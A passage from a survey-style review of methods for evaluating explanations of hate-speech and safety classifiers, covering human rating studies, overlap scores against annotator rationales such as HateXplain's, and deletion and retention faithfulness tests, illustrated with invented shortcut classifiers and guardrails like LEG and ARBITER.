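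Rating studies should deliberately include wrong verdicts and report their scores separately. Aziz did this with hate-speech classifications by BERT. People's trust in the explained result was 96–98% as high when BERT's verdict was wrong as when it was right. If ratings hardly depend on whether the verdict is correct, they are unlikely to depend on whether the stated reason is the real one.

### Asking raters to score faithfulness itself

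Some researchers try to get around the problem by asking raters about faithfulness directly, but raters need something to compare the explanation with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers have to assess faithfulness through proxies because a model's decision process isn't directly observable. Raters who have no proxy must rely on whatever they are shown.

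Crescenzi and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one supported by the evidence, which in their study is the post and any background material the system retrieved from Wikipedia, a slang dictionary or feminist books. This is a sensible check on whether the system has invented something, and people can carry it out. But "idiots" is in the forum post and supports a verdict of "toxic", so all four classifiers would get full marks. The annotators who checked HateXScore faced the same problem when they judged whether quoted words had influenced a prediction.

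Aziz asked for faithfulness ratings most directly. Eight people assessed 100 hate-speech classifications under four conditions:

- BERT's label alone;
- an explanation that GPT wrote on its own;
- an explanation that GPT wrote after seeing BERT's label;
- an explanation that GPT wrote after seeing the label and scores from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction.

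Each person rated plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness on five-point scales, giving 9,600 ratings in total. All three kinds of GPT explanation scored higher than the bare label on all three scales. The SHAP scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points.

Aziz found almost no correlation (r below 0.03) between people's faithfulness ratings and the "ground-truth faithfulness" of the explanations, and concludes that people couldn't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. But the ground truth came from the words that HateXplain's annotators had marked as reasons for the label, so it measures agreement with people's reasons, not with what BERT relied on. The result shows that the eight raters didn't tend to rate explanations as more faithful when they matched the annotators' words. It doesn't show whether the raters could have recognized an explanation that misrepresented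 what BERT relied on. Eight raters are also too few to draw conclusions about people in general, even with a large number of ratings.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) used made-up explanations, so they could be more certain that the explanations were unfaithful. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw predictions from a fictitious AI and could change their answers. The researchers set the predictions to be right half the time. Half the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

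Of the 23 people who later commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, and nobody remarked on it, although participants knew that the AI had only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Seven of the 40 people who read explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who didn't read any. The study was too small to establish a difference in behavior or trust, but it shows that people can find an explanation plausible even when it has no connection to any model.

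A more recent experiment, reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested four levels of faithfulness. The 200 participants saw line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes according to a peak or dip in one region, along with a heatmap meant to mark that region. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the heatmap covered the right place. Participants first saw the AI's answers for 20 graphs, which gave them far more information than raters in a moderation study usually have.

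When the heatmap was fully correct, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The figure was still 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, although by then people could predict the AI's answers barely better than by guessing. The ratings fell as the explanations got worse, but by much less than they should have. Among people shown the fully correct heatmap, those who felt they understood more were somewhat better at predicting the AI. This relationship mostly disappeared in the other groups.

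The simulated AI always followed the true rule, so a correct heatmap was right about both the AI and the task. When a classifier uses a shortcut, a faithful explanation is right about the classifier but looks wrong for the task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying these two kinds of correctness separately in future work. Their present result probably overstates how well ratings work, because no explanation in their design could get a higher rating by being plausible but false.

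Low ratings are just as hard to interpret as evidence about faithfulness. Di Bonaventura and colleagues report that ratings of usefulness fell by 47.78% and ratings of trustworthiness by 64.32% "after treatment", which meant after reading examples. Participants first said how useful and trustworthy they would consider a system that explains its classifications, compared with one that gives only the label. They then worked through a sample of 70 texts, each with up to four explanations, and answered again with those explanations in mind. The drop is therefore between what participants expected of explanations and what they thought after reading some.

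The percentages therefore compare an expectation about an imagined system with a reaction to particular outputs. Those outputs came from FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca, mT0 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, all small models from 2022 and 2023. The second pair of questions also left out the comparison with a bare label, and there was no control group. Participants complained mostly of logical errors and vagueness, which readers can see in the text itself. They had good reason to be disappointed, but how well an explanation is written doesn't show whether it names the right cause.

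In the same survey, 11 of the 15 researchers said that a good explanation should be coherent with human reasoning, and only three said that it should be coherent with the model's. If AI specialists mostly judge explanations by whether they fit human reasoning, the public probably will too, even when a questionnaire item is labelled "faithfulness".

Causal tests also have problems. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit the explanations language models give of their own answers, partly because trivial changes of wording can change a model's prediction. This is a real difficulty for tests that edit inputs, but it isn't a reason to ask raters instead, because raters would still lack the information the tests try to obtain.

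### What ratings are good for

An explanation should be useful as well as faithful. Moderators have large queues to work through, and users need to understand decisions. We can only find out whether an explanation helps them by testing it with people.

The best evidence on whether explanations make moderators faster comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-five professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with a general statement of the rule, and 800 with tags marking the target of the abuse and what made it abusive. The tags saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the average decision time, with no loss of accuracy. The general statement made no difference, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags.

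The tags came from human annotations. Calabrese and colleagues made 10% of the explanations wrong and included another 10% of posts that broke no rule, to imitate a good but imperfect system. The best existing model for producing such tags scored only about 53% on the standard accuracy measure for this task, so the saving shows what correct explanations could achieve. The study couldn't test faithfulness, because no classifier had made a decision for the tags to explain.

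Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested highlights from a working classifier. They asked 480 people to estimate what share of readers would call a comment toxic, choosing among four ranges. The comments deliberately included many that the classifier got wrong. People who saw its prediction were right 52.5% of the time without highlights and 52.4% with them. People with no help were right 54.4% of the time. Highlights did cut the time per comment from 11.9 seconds to 10.0, which cancelled out the delay caused by showing a prediction.

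Highlights also changed the kind of mistake people made. When highlights appeared without a prediction, the share of answers that underestimated a comment's toxicity rose from 27.6% to 35.3%, while the share that overestimated it fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues think that readers concentrated on the highlighted words and neglected the rest. A platform that wants to catch more abuse should measure the two kinds of error separately, because overall accuracy could stay the same even if people miss more abuse.

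In one of their comparisons, some participants saw highlights from a simple list of toxic keywords, which came from a different model and didn't necessarily match the classifier's reasons. These participants were about as accurate and as fast as those who saw the classifier's own highlights. Highlights can evidently save time by pointing to rude words, even if they don't faithfully show which words the classifier used.

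Explanations can affect moderators' mood and attitudes, which measures of accuracy and speed don't capture. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, had 283 people review tweets for hatred of Asian people and measured their mood before and after. Negative feelings rose by an average of 1.7 points among people who saw highlights and 3.4 points among those who saw no explanation. A third group saw an edited version of each tweet that the classifier would have accepted, and their agreement with stereotyped statements about Asian people increased more than that of the group with no explanation. Asking people how convincing an explanation is would not detect these effects, so researchers who care about moderators' welfare need to measure it directly.

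A good rating shows that people like the raters find explanations like those in the sample clear, relevant or convincing, depending on what they were asked. That is enough to choose between two ways of wording a notice, or to identify an explanation that is too vague to use. Raters can also uncover a shortcut if the explanation mentions it. It helps to ask them to mark any cited reason that the rules don't recognise, and to send those cases to the engineers rather than only averaging in a low score. Researchers who want to know whether people understand the classifier can also ask participants to predict its output. Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid (2026) did this with ten participants in *User-Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code-Mixed Hindi–English*.

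Clarity is also a legal requirement in the European Union, where Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content as illegal or against their terms. The statement must identify the law or term, explain why the content breaks it, give the facts the platform relied on, and disclose any use of automated means in the decision. Sekwenz and colleagues note that language models already help write these statements.

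Ratings by ordinary users are a reasonable way to check that a statement is easy to understand, and a lawyer can check that it cites the right rule. But if the decision was automatic, neither can confirm that the statement gives the facts the decision relied on. Suppose Mostly signature removes the forum post without human review, and the platform tells the user that the word "idiots" broke its rule against insults. The user would get a clear statement of a genuine breach, but the decision would have depended mostly on the signature. If a moderator had read the post and removed it for the insult, the same statement would be true.

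## Comparing explanations with reference rationales

Researchers can also collect people's judgments before any system has produced an explanation. Once annotators have marked a reference rationale for each post, researchers can score any number of systems against the same references without recruiting more people, which is much of the method's appeal.

### Token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC

Mathew and colleagues took the overlap scores for HateXplain from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, and later work on hate speech has largely kept them. If E is the set of words in the explanation and R is the reference rationale, then:

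- precision = |E ∩ R| / |E|, the share of the explanation's words that are in the reference;
- recall = |E ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the reference's words that are in the explanation;
- token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall);
- IOU (intersection over union) = |E ∩ R| / |E ∪ R|, the shared words divided by all the words in either set.

IOU F1 counts an explanation as matching a reference only if their IOU is above a threshold, which is 0.5 in HateXplain, and calculates F1 from the matches. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is for explanations that give every word a numerical score. Researchers gradually lower a cut-off score, calculate precision and recall at each step, and measure the area under the resulting curve. The maximum of 1 means that every word in the reference scores higher than every word outside it.

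Suppose annotators marked only "idiots" in the forum post, and the explanation highlights "idiots" and "ruined". Precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so token F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. IOU is 0.5, but HateXplain requires an IOU above 0.5 for a match, so the explanation gets no credit under IOU F1 even though it contains the whole reference.

Other papers use the name "IOU F1" for different calculations. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) uses it for plain IOU. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pass mark in its main text, but the formula in its appendix, 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), has none and is equivalent to token F1. For "idiots" and "ruined", the three definitions give 0, 0.5 and 0.67, so it's worth checking the definition before comparing figures from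 different papers.

None of these formulas contains anything about the classifier. For Mostly signature, whose log-odds are −3 + 5F + T, this has an odd result:

| Highlighted words | What they report | Token F1 | IOU |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | The minor cause only | 1 | 1 |
| idiots, Sent via ForumApp | Both causes | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Sent via ForumApp | The major cause only | 0 | 0 |

This metric gives the most misleading explanation the maximum score and the nearly true one zero. AUPRC has the same fault. If a faithful method split the signature's five units of log-odds evenly among its three words, "idiots" would rank fourth and AUPRC would be 0.25.

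### The HateXplain references

Mathew and colleagues used lists of offensive words to collect 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. They tried out 621 crowdworkers and kept 253 who could classify posts accurately. Three annotators labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three annotators then highlighted the words that could justify the label. The researchers couldn't always get the original annotators back for this step, so some highlights justify a label that someone else gave.

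Annotators highlighted about 5.5 of the 23.4 words in an average post, so an explanation that highlighted the entire post would have a precision of about 0.23, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of about 0.38. Mathew and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and explanation method, and four scored between 0.36 and 0.39. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that a token F1 of 0.4 on this dataset is little better than the score for highlighting every word. Brandl and Eberle (2024) avoid this problem in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* by using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for an explanation that highlights everything.

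The references are also repetitive. The three most common content words in the hateful highlights appear in 30% of hateful posts, and the equivalent three for offensive posts appear in 47% of offensive posts. A fixed list of slurs would match many references, whatever the classifier had relied on. Each set of three also includes an ordinary group name, a variant of "Muslims" in one and "white" in the other. Group names are the best-known spurious feature in moderation, so an explanation can get a high overlap score by highlighting words that should worry an auditor.

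The results on individual models are now mainly of historical interest. BERT's highlights, from either LIME or attention weights, had a higher token F1 and AUPRC than those of the simpler networks trained on labels alone, but a lower IOU F1. The highest AUPRC, 0.841, came from the attention weights of a small recurrent network that Mathew and colleagues trained to match the references.

### When annotators mark different words

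Muscato and colleagues measured how much annotators agree about rationales and found an average IOU of 0.35 in HateXplain. If one annotator's highlights were scored against another's, as a classifier's are, they would typically miss the 0.5 pass mark. Agreement was higher, at 0.67, in HateBRXplain, a Portuguese dataset that two experts annotated.

One of their examples is a post attacking people who support immigration and Muslim refugees. Two annotators called it hate speech and one called it offensive. All three marked "immigration" and "islamic", but only the one who chose "offensive" marked "idiot". A majority vote produces a six-word reference without "idiot". An explanation that cited only "idiot" would have a token F1 of 0, while one that cited only "islamic" would get 0.29. The annotators' choice is reasonable because hate speech is defined partly by its target, but it's a poor basis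 for deciding whether a classifier has learned to react to the word "islamic" by itself.

Researchers can keep more of the disagreement between annotators by including every word that any annotator marked, or by weighting each word by the share of annotators who marked it. Muscato and colleagues trained models on both kinds of reference and found that softer references generally improved overlap, though not on every score. The scores were often inconsistent with each other. Across about ten model configurations on HateXplain, the correlation between IOU F1 and AUPRC was 0.01. That estimate is imprecise because there were so few configurations, but researchers who report only one of the two scores could easily have ranked their systems differently with the other.

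Overlap also varies with the group a post targets. Talukdar and colleagues scored words for BERT using Integrated Gradients, which derives each word's contribution from the gradients of the prediction. They then compared these scores with the HateXplain references. The average AUPRC was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees, a difference of 0.11, but the paper reports a difference of 0.08 for this model. It also gives two accuracies for what appears to be the same RoBERTa baseline, so its smaller differences may be unreliable.

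A lower score for refugees might mean that the explanations were worse, or that BERT relied on different words in those posts. The lower score might also come from the annotations. Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous annotations can lower the score, and that averages for small groups such as refugees are less certain. AUPRC also tends to be higher when annotators mark a larger share of the words, even if the ranking is random, and simply comparing group averages doesn't account for this.

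Talukdar and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap. Teaching RoBERTa to predict the reference words raised AUPRC from 0.55 to 0.58 but barely changed the gap. Penalising it for internal representations that revealed the targeted group reduced the gap from 0.058 to 0.036. A smaller gap means that the explanations match annotators' reasons more equally across groups, but not that they are equally accurate about the model's reasoning, since a method that failed to reveal a shortcut equally often for every group would have no gap.

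### LEG's score and LIME's

Islam and Surdeanu report a much larger difference for their guardrail LEG. On AEGIS2.0, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, the largest version of LEG had a word-level F1 of 79.60 out of 100 for identifying unsafe words, compared with 31.74 for LIME. They conclude that training the explanation together with the classifier works better than applying an explanation method after training.

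Islam and Surdeanu produced the references by asking GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. If both answers agreed with the dataset's label, they kept the words listed in both. For a request to hack into an account, for example, they kept "hack" and "steal personal data" but dropped "account", which was listed in only one. This is a sensible way to detect when a model accepts whatever the question assumes. The method produced references for 65.7% of AEGIS2.0, which are probably the clearer cases.

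LEG had learned from references of the same kind, whereas LIME used them only to set the cut-off for highlighting a word. Another of the paper's baselines gives an idea of how much that training helped. This model labels words but never judges a prompt, so its highlights don't explain a verdict. It still scored 69.53, more than twice LIME's score.

Islam and Surdeanu also applied LIME to a different classifier, a baseline with the same underlying language model as LEG but no training on word labels. The two classifiers had almost the same F1 scores on AEGIS2.0 prompts, 87.37 for the baseline and 87.54 for LEG. But they may have relied on different words to reach those scores, and the comparison changes both the classifier and the explanation method.

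LIME's low score could therefore mean that it misidentified the words that mattered to the baseline classifier, or that it identified them correctly but GPT-4o-mini would choose different ones. The first is probably part of the explanation, because SHAP scored 45.94 on the same classifier, so the difference must come from the explanation methods and how Islam and Surdeanu applied them.

There are also some signs that the baseline used different words. After training on AEGIS2.0, it did worse than LEG on prompts from another dataset, ToxicChat, with an F1 of 61.24 against 69.98. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process, the baseline wrongly flagged 33.6% of the harmless prompts and LEG flagged 22.0%. A classifier that relied more on peculiarities of its training data would behave like this. However, the small LEG flagged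 slightly more harmless XSTest prompts than the small baseline, which doesn't fit the pattern. If the larger baseline did rely on such peculiarities, LIME's score would be low partly because it correctly identified them.

Masking the three words that LEG marked most confidently reduced LEG's F1 on AEGIS2.0 from 87.75 to 37.8, but Islam and Surdeanu didn't run the same test on LIME's words. Masking those words and rerunning the baseline would help to show whether LIME was wrong. Running LIME on LEG would separate the effect of the classifier from that of the explanation method.

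LEG's highlights make sense to at least one person, the paper's only expert annotator. On 50 AEGIS2.0 prompts, the largest LEG had an F1 of 66.11 against the expert's marks, compared with 53.28 for GPT-4o-mini when asked directly for unsafe words. LEG had evidently learned to do more than copy GPT-4o-mini, its teacher. But agreement with a person's references, like agreement with GPT-4o-mini's, doesn't establish what the classifier used to make its decision.

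Brandl and Eberle found that a large difference in overlap with human rationales need not mean a difference in faithfulness. They asked four language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews and pick out the words behind each answer. They also used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network to the input. On English reviews, the words that three of the models picked agreed moderately with people's choices, with kappas of 0.53 to 0.60. Agreement between people and the words identified by relevance propagation was slight at best. Yet when they masked the words, neither kind of explanation was consistently more faithful than the other. Film reviews are easier to classify than moderation content, and the models had been told how many words to pick, based on the number of words people had marked. Even so, the result is a reason not to take LEG's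 lead over LIME to mean that LEG is more faithful.

### Training on rationales

Instead of only scoring explanations against references, researchers can train a system to match them. The overlap score may then rise for several reasons, which are easiest to see in Mostly signature. Suppose its explanation used to highlight "Sent via ForumApp" and, after training, highlights "idiots":

| Formula after training | What changed | Probability of "toxic" for "Thanks, that fixed it. Sent via ForumApp" |
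|---|---|---|
| −3 + 5F + T | Only the display | 0.881 |
| −3 + 5F + 6T | The decision, but the shortcut remains | 0.881 |
| −3 + 6T | The decision, and the shortcut is gone | 0.047 |

In all three cases token F1 rises from 0 to 1. Only the last classifier stops flagging the harmless post.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, train BERT's attention to match reference rationales. Attention weights control how much each word contributes as the network builds its representation of the text. The version of BERT they used has 144 attention heads across 12 layers, each head with its own weights. They choose one head and add a penalty to the training objective for the squared difference between its weights and the reference rationale. A setting called α controls the size of the penalty. After training,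 the explanation consists of the words to which that head gives the most weight.

As Eilertsen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 100 on HateXplain, IOU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572. Label accuracy hardly changed, and neither did a measure of how well the model separates toxic from normal posts that mention particular groups. Classifiers that rely on different words can get similar scores, so the stable results don't prove that the model still made its decisions in the same way. But we would expect them if training had mostly changed the displayed explanation. The other 143 heads were free to carry information about any word in the post. Eilertsen and colleagues also got much the same results whichever head they trained in layers 6 to 11, which suggests that the chosen head needn't have had any special role in the verdict.

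An example from Eilertsen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The model correctly labelled a post containing a reclaimed slur as non-offensive, while the trained attention head gave 99% of its weight to the slur. They suggest that attention training may help a model distinguish in-group usage from attacks. But it is hard to see how highlighting the slur explains a "non-offensive" label. The head may have learned to find words that annotators would mark in an offensive post. The training penalty applied only to posts labelled offensive or hateful, so the head was never trained on what to highlight in a harmless one.

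Another example of how attention training might affect decisions is a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes. The probability of "hate speech" was 7% without attention training and 39% with it, but "offensive" remained the most likely label. The two models were trained separately and can differ on a single post by chance, so attributing the difference to the rationales would require many more posts.

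Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, change the classifier's training but not the explanation method. They train the model to score a post's reference words, without the rest of the text, higher for the correct label than random selections of words from the same post. They try many weightings of this objective against ordinary classification and measure how much LIME's explanations overlap with the reference words. LIME relies only on how predictions respond to changes in the text, so a consistent rise in overlap means that the classifier itself responds differently.

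The gains were small for the neural models. On HateXplain, AUPRC rose by 1.1 percentage points for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points of AUPRC but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. It may have lost accuracy because it gave up a shortcut that also predicts the labels of test posts from the same source, or because it ignored useful context. Testing it on posts in which the suspected feature no longer predicts the label would distinguish the two causes. Resck and colleagues leave whether their method reduces shortcuts to future work, partly because they trained only the final layer of their neural models.

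When a paper trains a model's explanations, a second explanation method that the training didn't target can help to show whether the way the model decides also changed. In HateXplain, training the small recurrent network on rationales raised the AUPRC of its attention weights from 0.643 to 0.841, but raised LIME's AUPRC only from 0.650 to 0.685. The network's responses to words may have shifted a little towards the references, but its attention weights shifted far more. For BERT, training on rationales lowered LIME's overlap on all three scores, even though the deletion test result and the measures of bias against groups improved. A team that selected models by LIME's overlap would therefore have rejected the model that did better on those other measures.

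### When low overlap is evidence of a shortcut

Overlap is much more useful if another test has shown that the explanation is faithful. Resck and colleagues give the example of two explanations of a positive film review, one that highlights sensible words and one that highlights irrelevant ones. Both may be faithful to the models that produced them. If the second is faithful, its poor match with people's reasons reveals a fault in the classifier. Likewise, once an evaluator knows that Mostly signature relies on "Sent via ForumApp", an overlap of 0 is good evidence that something is wrong, and the evaluator can identify the problem from the highlighted words.

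Low overlap is stronger evidence of a shortcut when it occurs much more often with a shortcut than without one. Suppose that faithful explanations have low overlap on 80% of posts when the classifier uses a shortcut, and on 30% when it doesn't, because annotators often leave out words that matter. Low overlap on one post then multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which would raise an evaluator's estimate of the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 40%. If the highlights have no connection with the classifier, low overlap is equally likely in both cases, and the estimate should stay at 20%.

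Precision is better than F1 for this purpose because F1 also depends on recall, and low recall may only mean that the classifier needed fewer words than the annotators marked. In the LEG study, for instance, most disagreements between the expert and GPT-4o-mini were about where a phrase ended, with one marking "kill someone" and the other just "kill". Low precision means that the classifier used words outside the reference. It's safest to count a word as outside only if no annotator marked it, and to look for words that recur across many posts. Someone who knows the rules then has to read those words in context, because a word such as "you" can be part of a threat without seeming important enough to mark.

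Similarly, high overlap with a reference rationale doesn't show that a classifier is sound. The reference may include a group name that the classifier relies on too heavily. Even if a test has shown that the cited words matter, the explanation may be incomplete. For example, an explanation that cites only "idiots" is incomplete for the invented classifier Both, which also requires the signature.

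Harmless posts that the classifier flags by mistake are some of the best places to look for a shortcut, but HateXplain has no reference rationales for posts labelled normal, so its overlap scores exclude them. An evaluator with a faithful explanation doesn't need a reference for these posts. For example, nothing in "Thanks, that fixed it. Sent via ForumApp" breaks a rule, so if the classifier labels it toxic, any words the explanation highlights are worth investigating.

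## Removing or keeping the cited words

The most direct way to check an explanation against the classifier is to edit the post and run the classifier again. If the cited words produced the verdict, removing them should make the classifier much less confident in it, and keeping only those words should leave its confidence about the same.

### The two scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into the two scores that later moderation papers use. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its original verdict on the full text x, and let E be the words that the explanation cites. Then:

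- comprehensiveness (the deletion test) = p(x) − p(x without E);
- sufficiency gap (the retention test) = p(x) − p(E alone).

A large comprehensiveness score and a small sufficiency gap both count in the explanation's favor. Either can be negative, which means the edit made the classifier more confident. Some papers reverse the sign of the sufficiency gap to make higher scores better, so it's worth checking which version a table uses.

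Many explanation methods score every word instead of selecting some, so the evaluator must decide how many of the top-scoring words count as cited. DeYoung and colleagues use the average number that people marked in the same dataset. To avoid relying on a single cut-off, they also offer the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the falls in probability after removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn. AOPC suits long documents better than posts, because an average post in HateXplain has about 23 words and the 1% step removes less than one.

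Papers also differ in how they average the falls. The ERASER formula includes the starting point, where the fall is zero, but Islam and colleagues leave it out when they calculate AOPC for their guardrail ARBITER. Falls of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would average 0.4 with the starting point and 0.5 without it.

### Scores for the four forum classifiers

All four invented classifiers explain their verdict on "You idiots ruined this thread. Sent via ForumApp" by highlighting "idiots". Deleting that word leaves the signature without an insult (F = 1, T = 0), and keeping only that word leaves the insult without a signature (F = 0, T = 1). The scores, calculated before rounding, are:

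| Classifier | Probability for the full post | Without "idiots" | "idiots" alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult only | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0 |
| Mostly signature | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.072 | 0.833 |
| Either | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

A deletion test alone would pass Both, and a retention test alone would pass Either. The pair of scores differs for each classifier, whereas human ratings and overlap scores are the same for all of them. The two scores have to stay separate, because subtracting the gap from comprehensiveness gives 0 for Either and for Both.

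An explanation that cites the words the classifier relies on also scores well on these tests. If Mostly signature highlighted "Sent via ForumApp", the explanation would have a comprehensiveness of 0.833 and a sufficiency gap of 0.072, but a token F1 of zero against the annotators' words.

However, a classifier can score badly without using a shortcut. If the post had said "You idiots and morons", deleting "idiots" would leave "morons" to support the label Insult, so comprehensiveness would be zero even for a classifier that works correctly.

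A good score also doesn't prove that every cited word mattered. An explanation that cites both "idiots" and the signature scores 0.905 and 0 for all four classifiers, including the Insult only classifier, which doesn't use the signature. Citing the entire post would score just as well. The scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of similar length.

### ARBITER's deletion test

Islam and colleagues trained three versions of ARBITER, one each on AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, and tested each version on all three datasets. For each of the nine pairs of training and test datasets, they took the unsafe prompts that the guardrail had correctly flagged and searched each prompt for the phrases it had cited. They deleted the first phrase, then the first two, the first three and all of them. After each deletion they reran the whole guardrail, so it wrote new reasoning about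 the shortened prompt.

The mean probability of "unsafe" started at almost 1 in every pair. Deleting all the matched phrases lowered it by 0.439 to 0.808, and AOPC averaged 0.531. These drops are large enough that the cited phrases probably matter to the verdict.

The weakest result came from the version trained and tested on WildGuardMix, which fell only to 0.561, while the other two versions fell to 0.392 and 0.425 on the same test set. The WildGuardMix version therefore depended least on the phrases it cited there, even though those phrases best matched the reference phrases, with an overlap F1 of 78.12 against 72.38 for the AEGIS2.0 version and 62.71 for the ToxicChat version.

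Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because each version was tested only on those it had flagged. The ToxicChat version missed 36% of the unsafe prompts, probably the less obvious ones, so its result is hard to compare with the others. But the AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix versions missed 15.5% and 13.7%, and these rates are too similar to explain much of the gap between those two versions.

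One possible explanation for the remaining 0.561 is that the shortened prompts were still harmful, because ARBITER cited one unsafe phrase and left out another, or quoted a phrase inexactly and the matching missed it. In that case, "unsafe" was still the right verdict and the explanation was only incomplete.

ARBITER may also have learned the typical phrasing of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. Tasawong and colleagues noticed that many are commands, and deleting a few phrases from a command usually leaves a command. Relying on that form would be a shortcut, and it would explain why the version trained on WildGuardMix kept the most confidence. Or ARBITER may have treated the gaps themselves as a sign of harm. It has to generate an argument for a harmful reading of every prompt before it classifies it, so it could have inferred what was missing.

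Someone who knows the rules could settle part of this by relabelling the shortened prompts. A high probability of "unsafe" on prompts that are now harmless would be worrying. The number of changed verdicts would also help, because a mean of 0.561 could come from prompts that all ended up near the middle, or from a little over half that stayed near 1 while the rest fell to almost 0.

A random-deletion control would show how much of the fall comes from damaging the prompt, whichever words are removed. The probabilities started near 1, so almost any disturbance could only lower them. Most of the 0.439 fall could be attributed to the cited phrases if deleting the same number of uncited words lowered the probability by 0.05, but little of it could if that deletion lowered the probability by 0.35. The control should remove unbroken runs of words as long as the cited phrases, because deleting scattered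 words damages a prompt differently.

DeYoung and colleagues' results for random words show how much the baseline can vary. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, random words had an average sufficiency gap of 0.487. Words chosen by attention weights did worse, at 0.583. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the gap for random words was only 0.005 with a different model. Without the baseline, a reader couldn't tell whether a gap of 0.4 was good.

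Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, tested explanatory keywords by removing them from Instagram comments. As controls, they removed either random words or random words that no annotator had marked as a reason for the label. Removing the keywords hurt classification more than removing random words did. By this test, keywords from SHAP and LIME were more faithful than those marked by people or listed by a language model.

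The control with unmarked words can also help find shortcuts. Under Mostly signature, the signature is among the unmarked words, and deleting it lowers the score far more than deleting "idiots" does. An unexpectedly large fall in that control is therefore a reason to investigate the classifier.

Carvalho and colleagues removed up to seven words from comments that averaged 12 to 15 words. When too little text remained, they counted the comment as not offensive. This rule guarantees an error for a short offensive comment, whichever words the explanation cited.

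### HateXScore's masking test

For quotation faithfulness, Hu and Lee replace the quoted words with a mask placeholder instead of deleting them. For "hateful" verdicts, the score is the size of the change in the probability of "hateful". For "non-hateful" verdicts, it is one minus that size. An explanation that quotes nothing or the entire post gets 0, so it can't score well by quoting everything, although it could still quote all but one word. The score also ignores the direction of the change. If masking a quotation raised the probability of "hateful" from 0.6 to 0.9, the quoted words had been lowering that probability. Comprehensiveness would be −0.3, but quotation faithfulness would be 0.3.

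Hu and Lee scored seven language models on six datasets. On HateXplain, GPT-4o had the highest quotation faithfulness, at 0.677, and Mistral-7B the lowest, at 0.195. From smallest to largest, the three sizes of Gemma scored 0.294, 0.447 and 0.365, although the two larger ones were more accurate than the smallest. Hu and Lee take results like this to mean that larger models don't necessarily give better explanations.

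These comparisons are less secure than they look, because the reversed rule gives models higher scores for calling posts non-hateful. The highest quotation faithfulness in the study, 0.885, came from GPT-4o on the HASOC dataset when the prompt included two examples. About half of those posts are hateful, but GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.504 and an F1 of 0.057, so it called nearly all of them non-hateful. By the printed formula, masking its quotations changed the probability by only about 0.1 on average, so they made little difference despite the high score.

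Even that inference is tentative, because some of the results don't fit the printed formulas. For the same run, Hu and Lee report that 99.6% of the explanations passed the consistency check. The check is supposed to fail a non-hateful explanation that names a protected group, yet 85% of the explanations got credit for naming one.

The three annotators who checked the quotation faithfulness score judged 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. Hu and Lee converted the score to a yes or no with a cut-off of 0.3 and treated it as a fourth rater. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.783 with the score included and 0.758 for the annotators alone.

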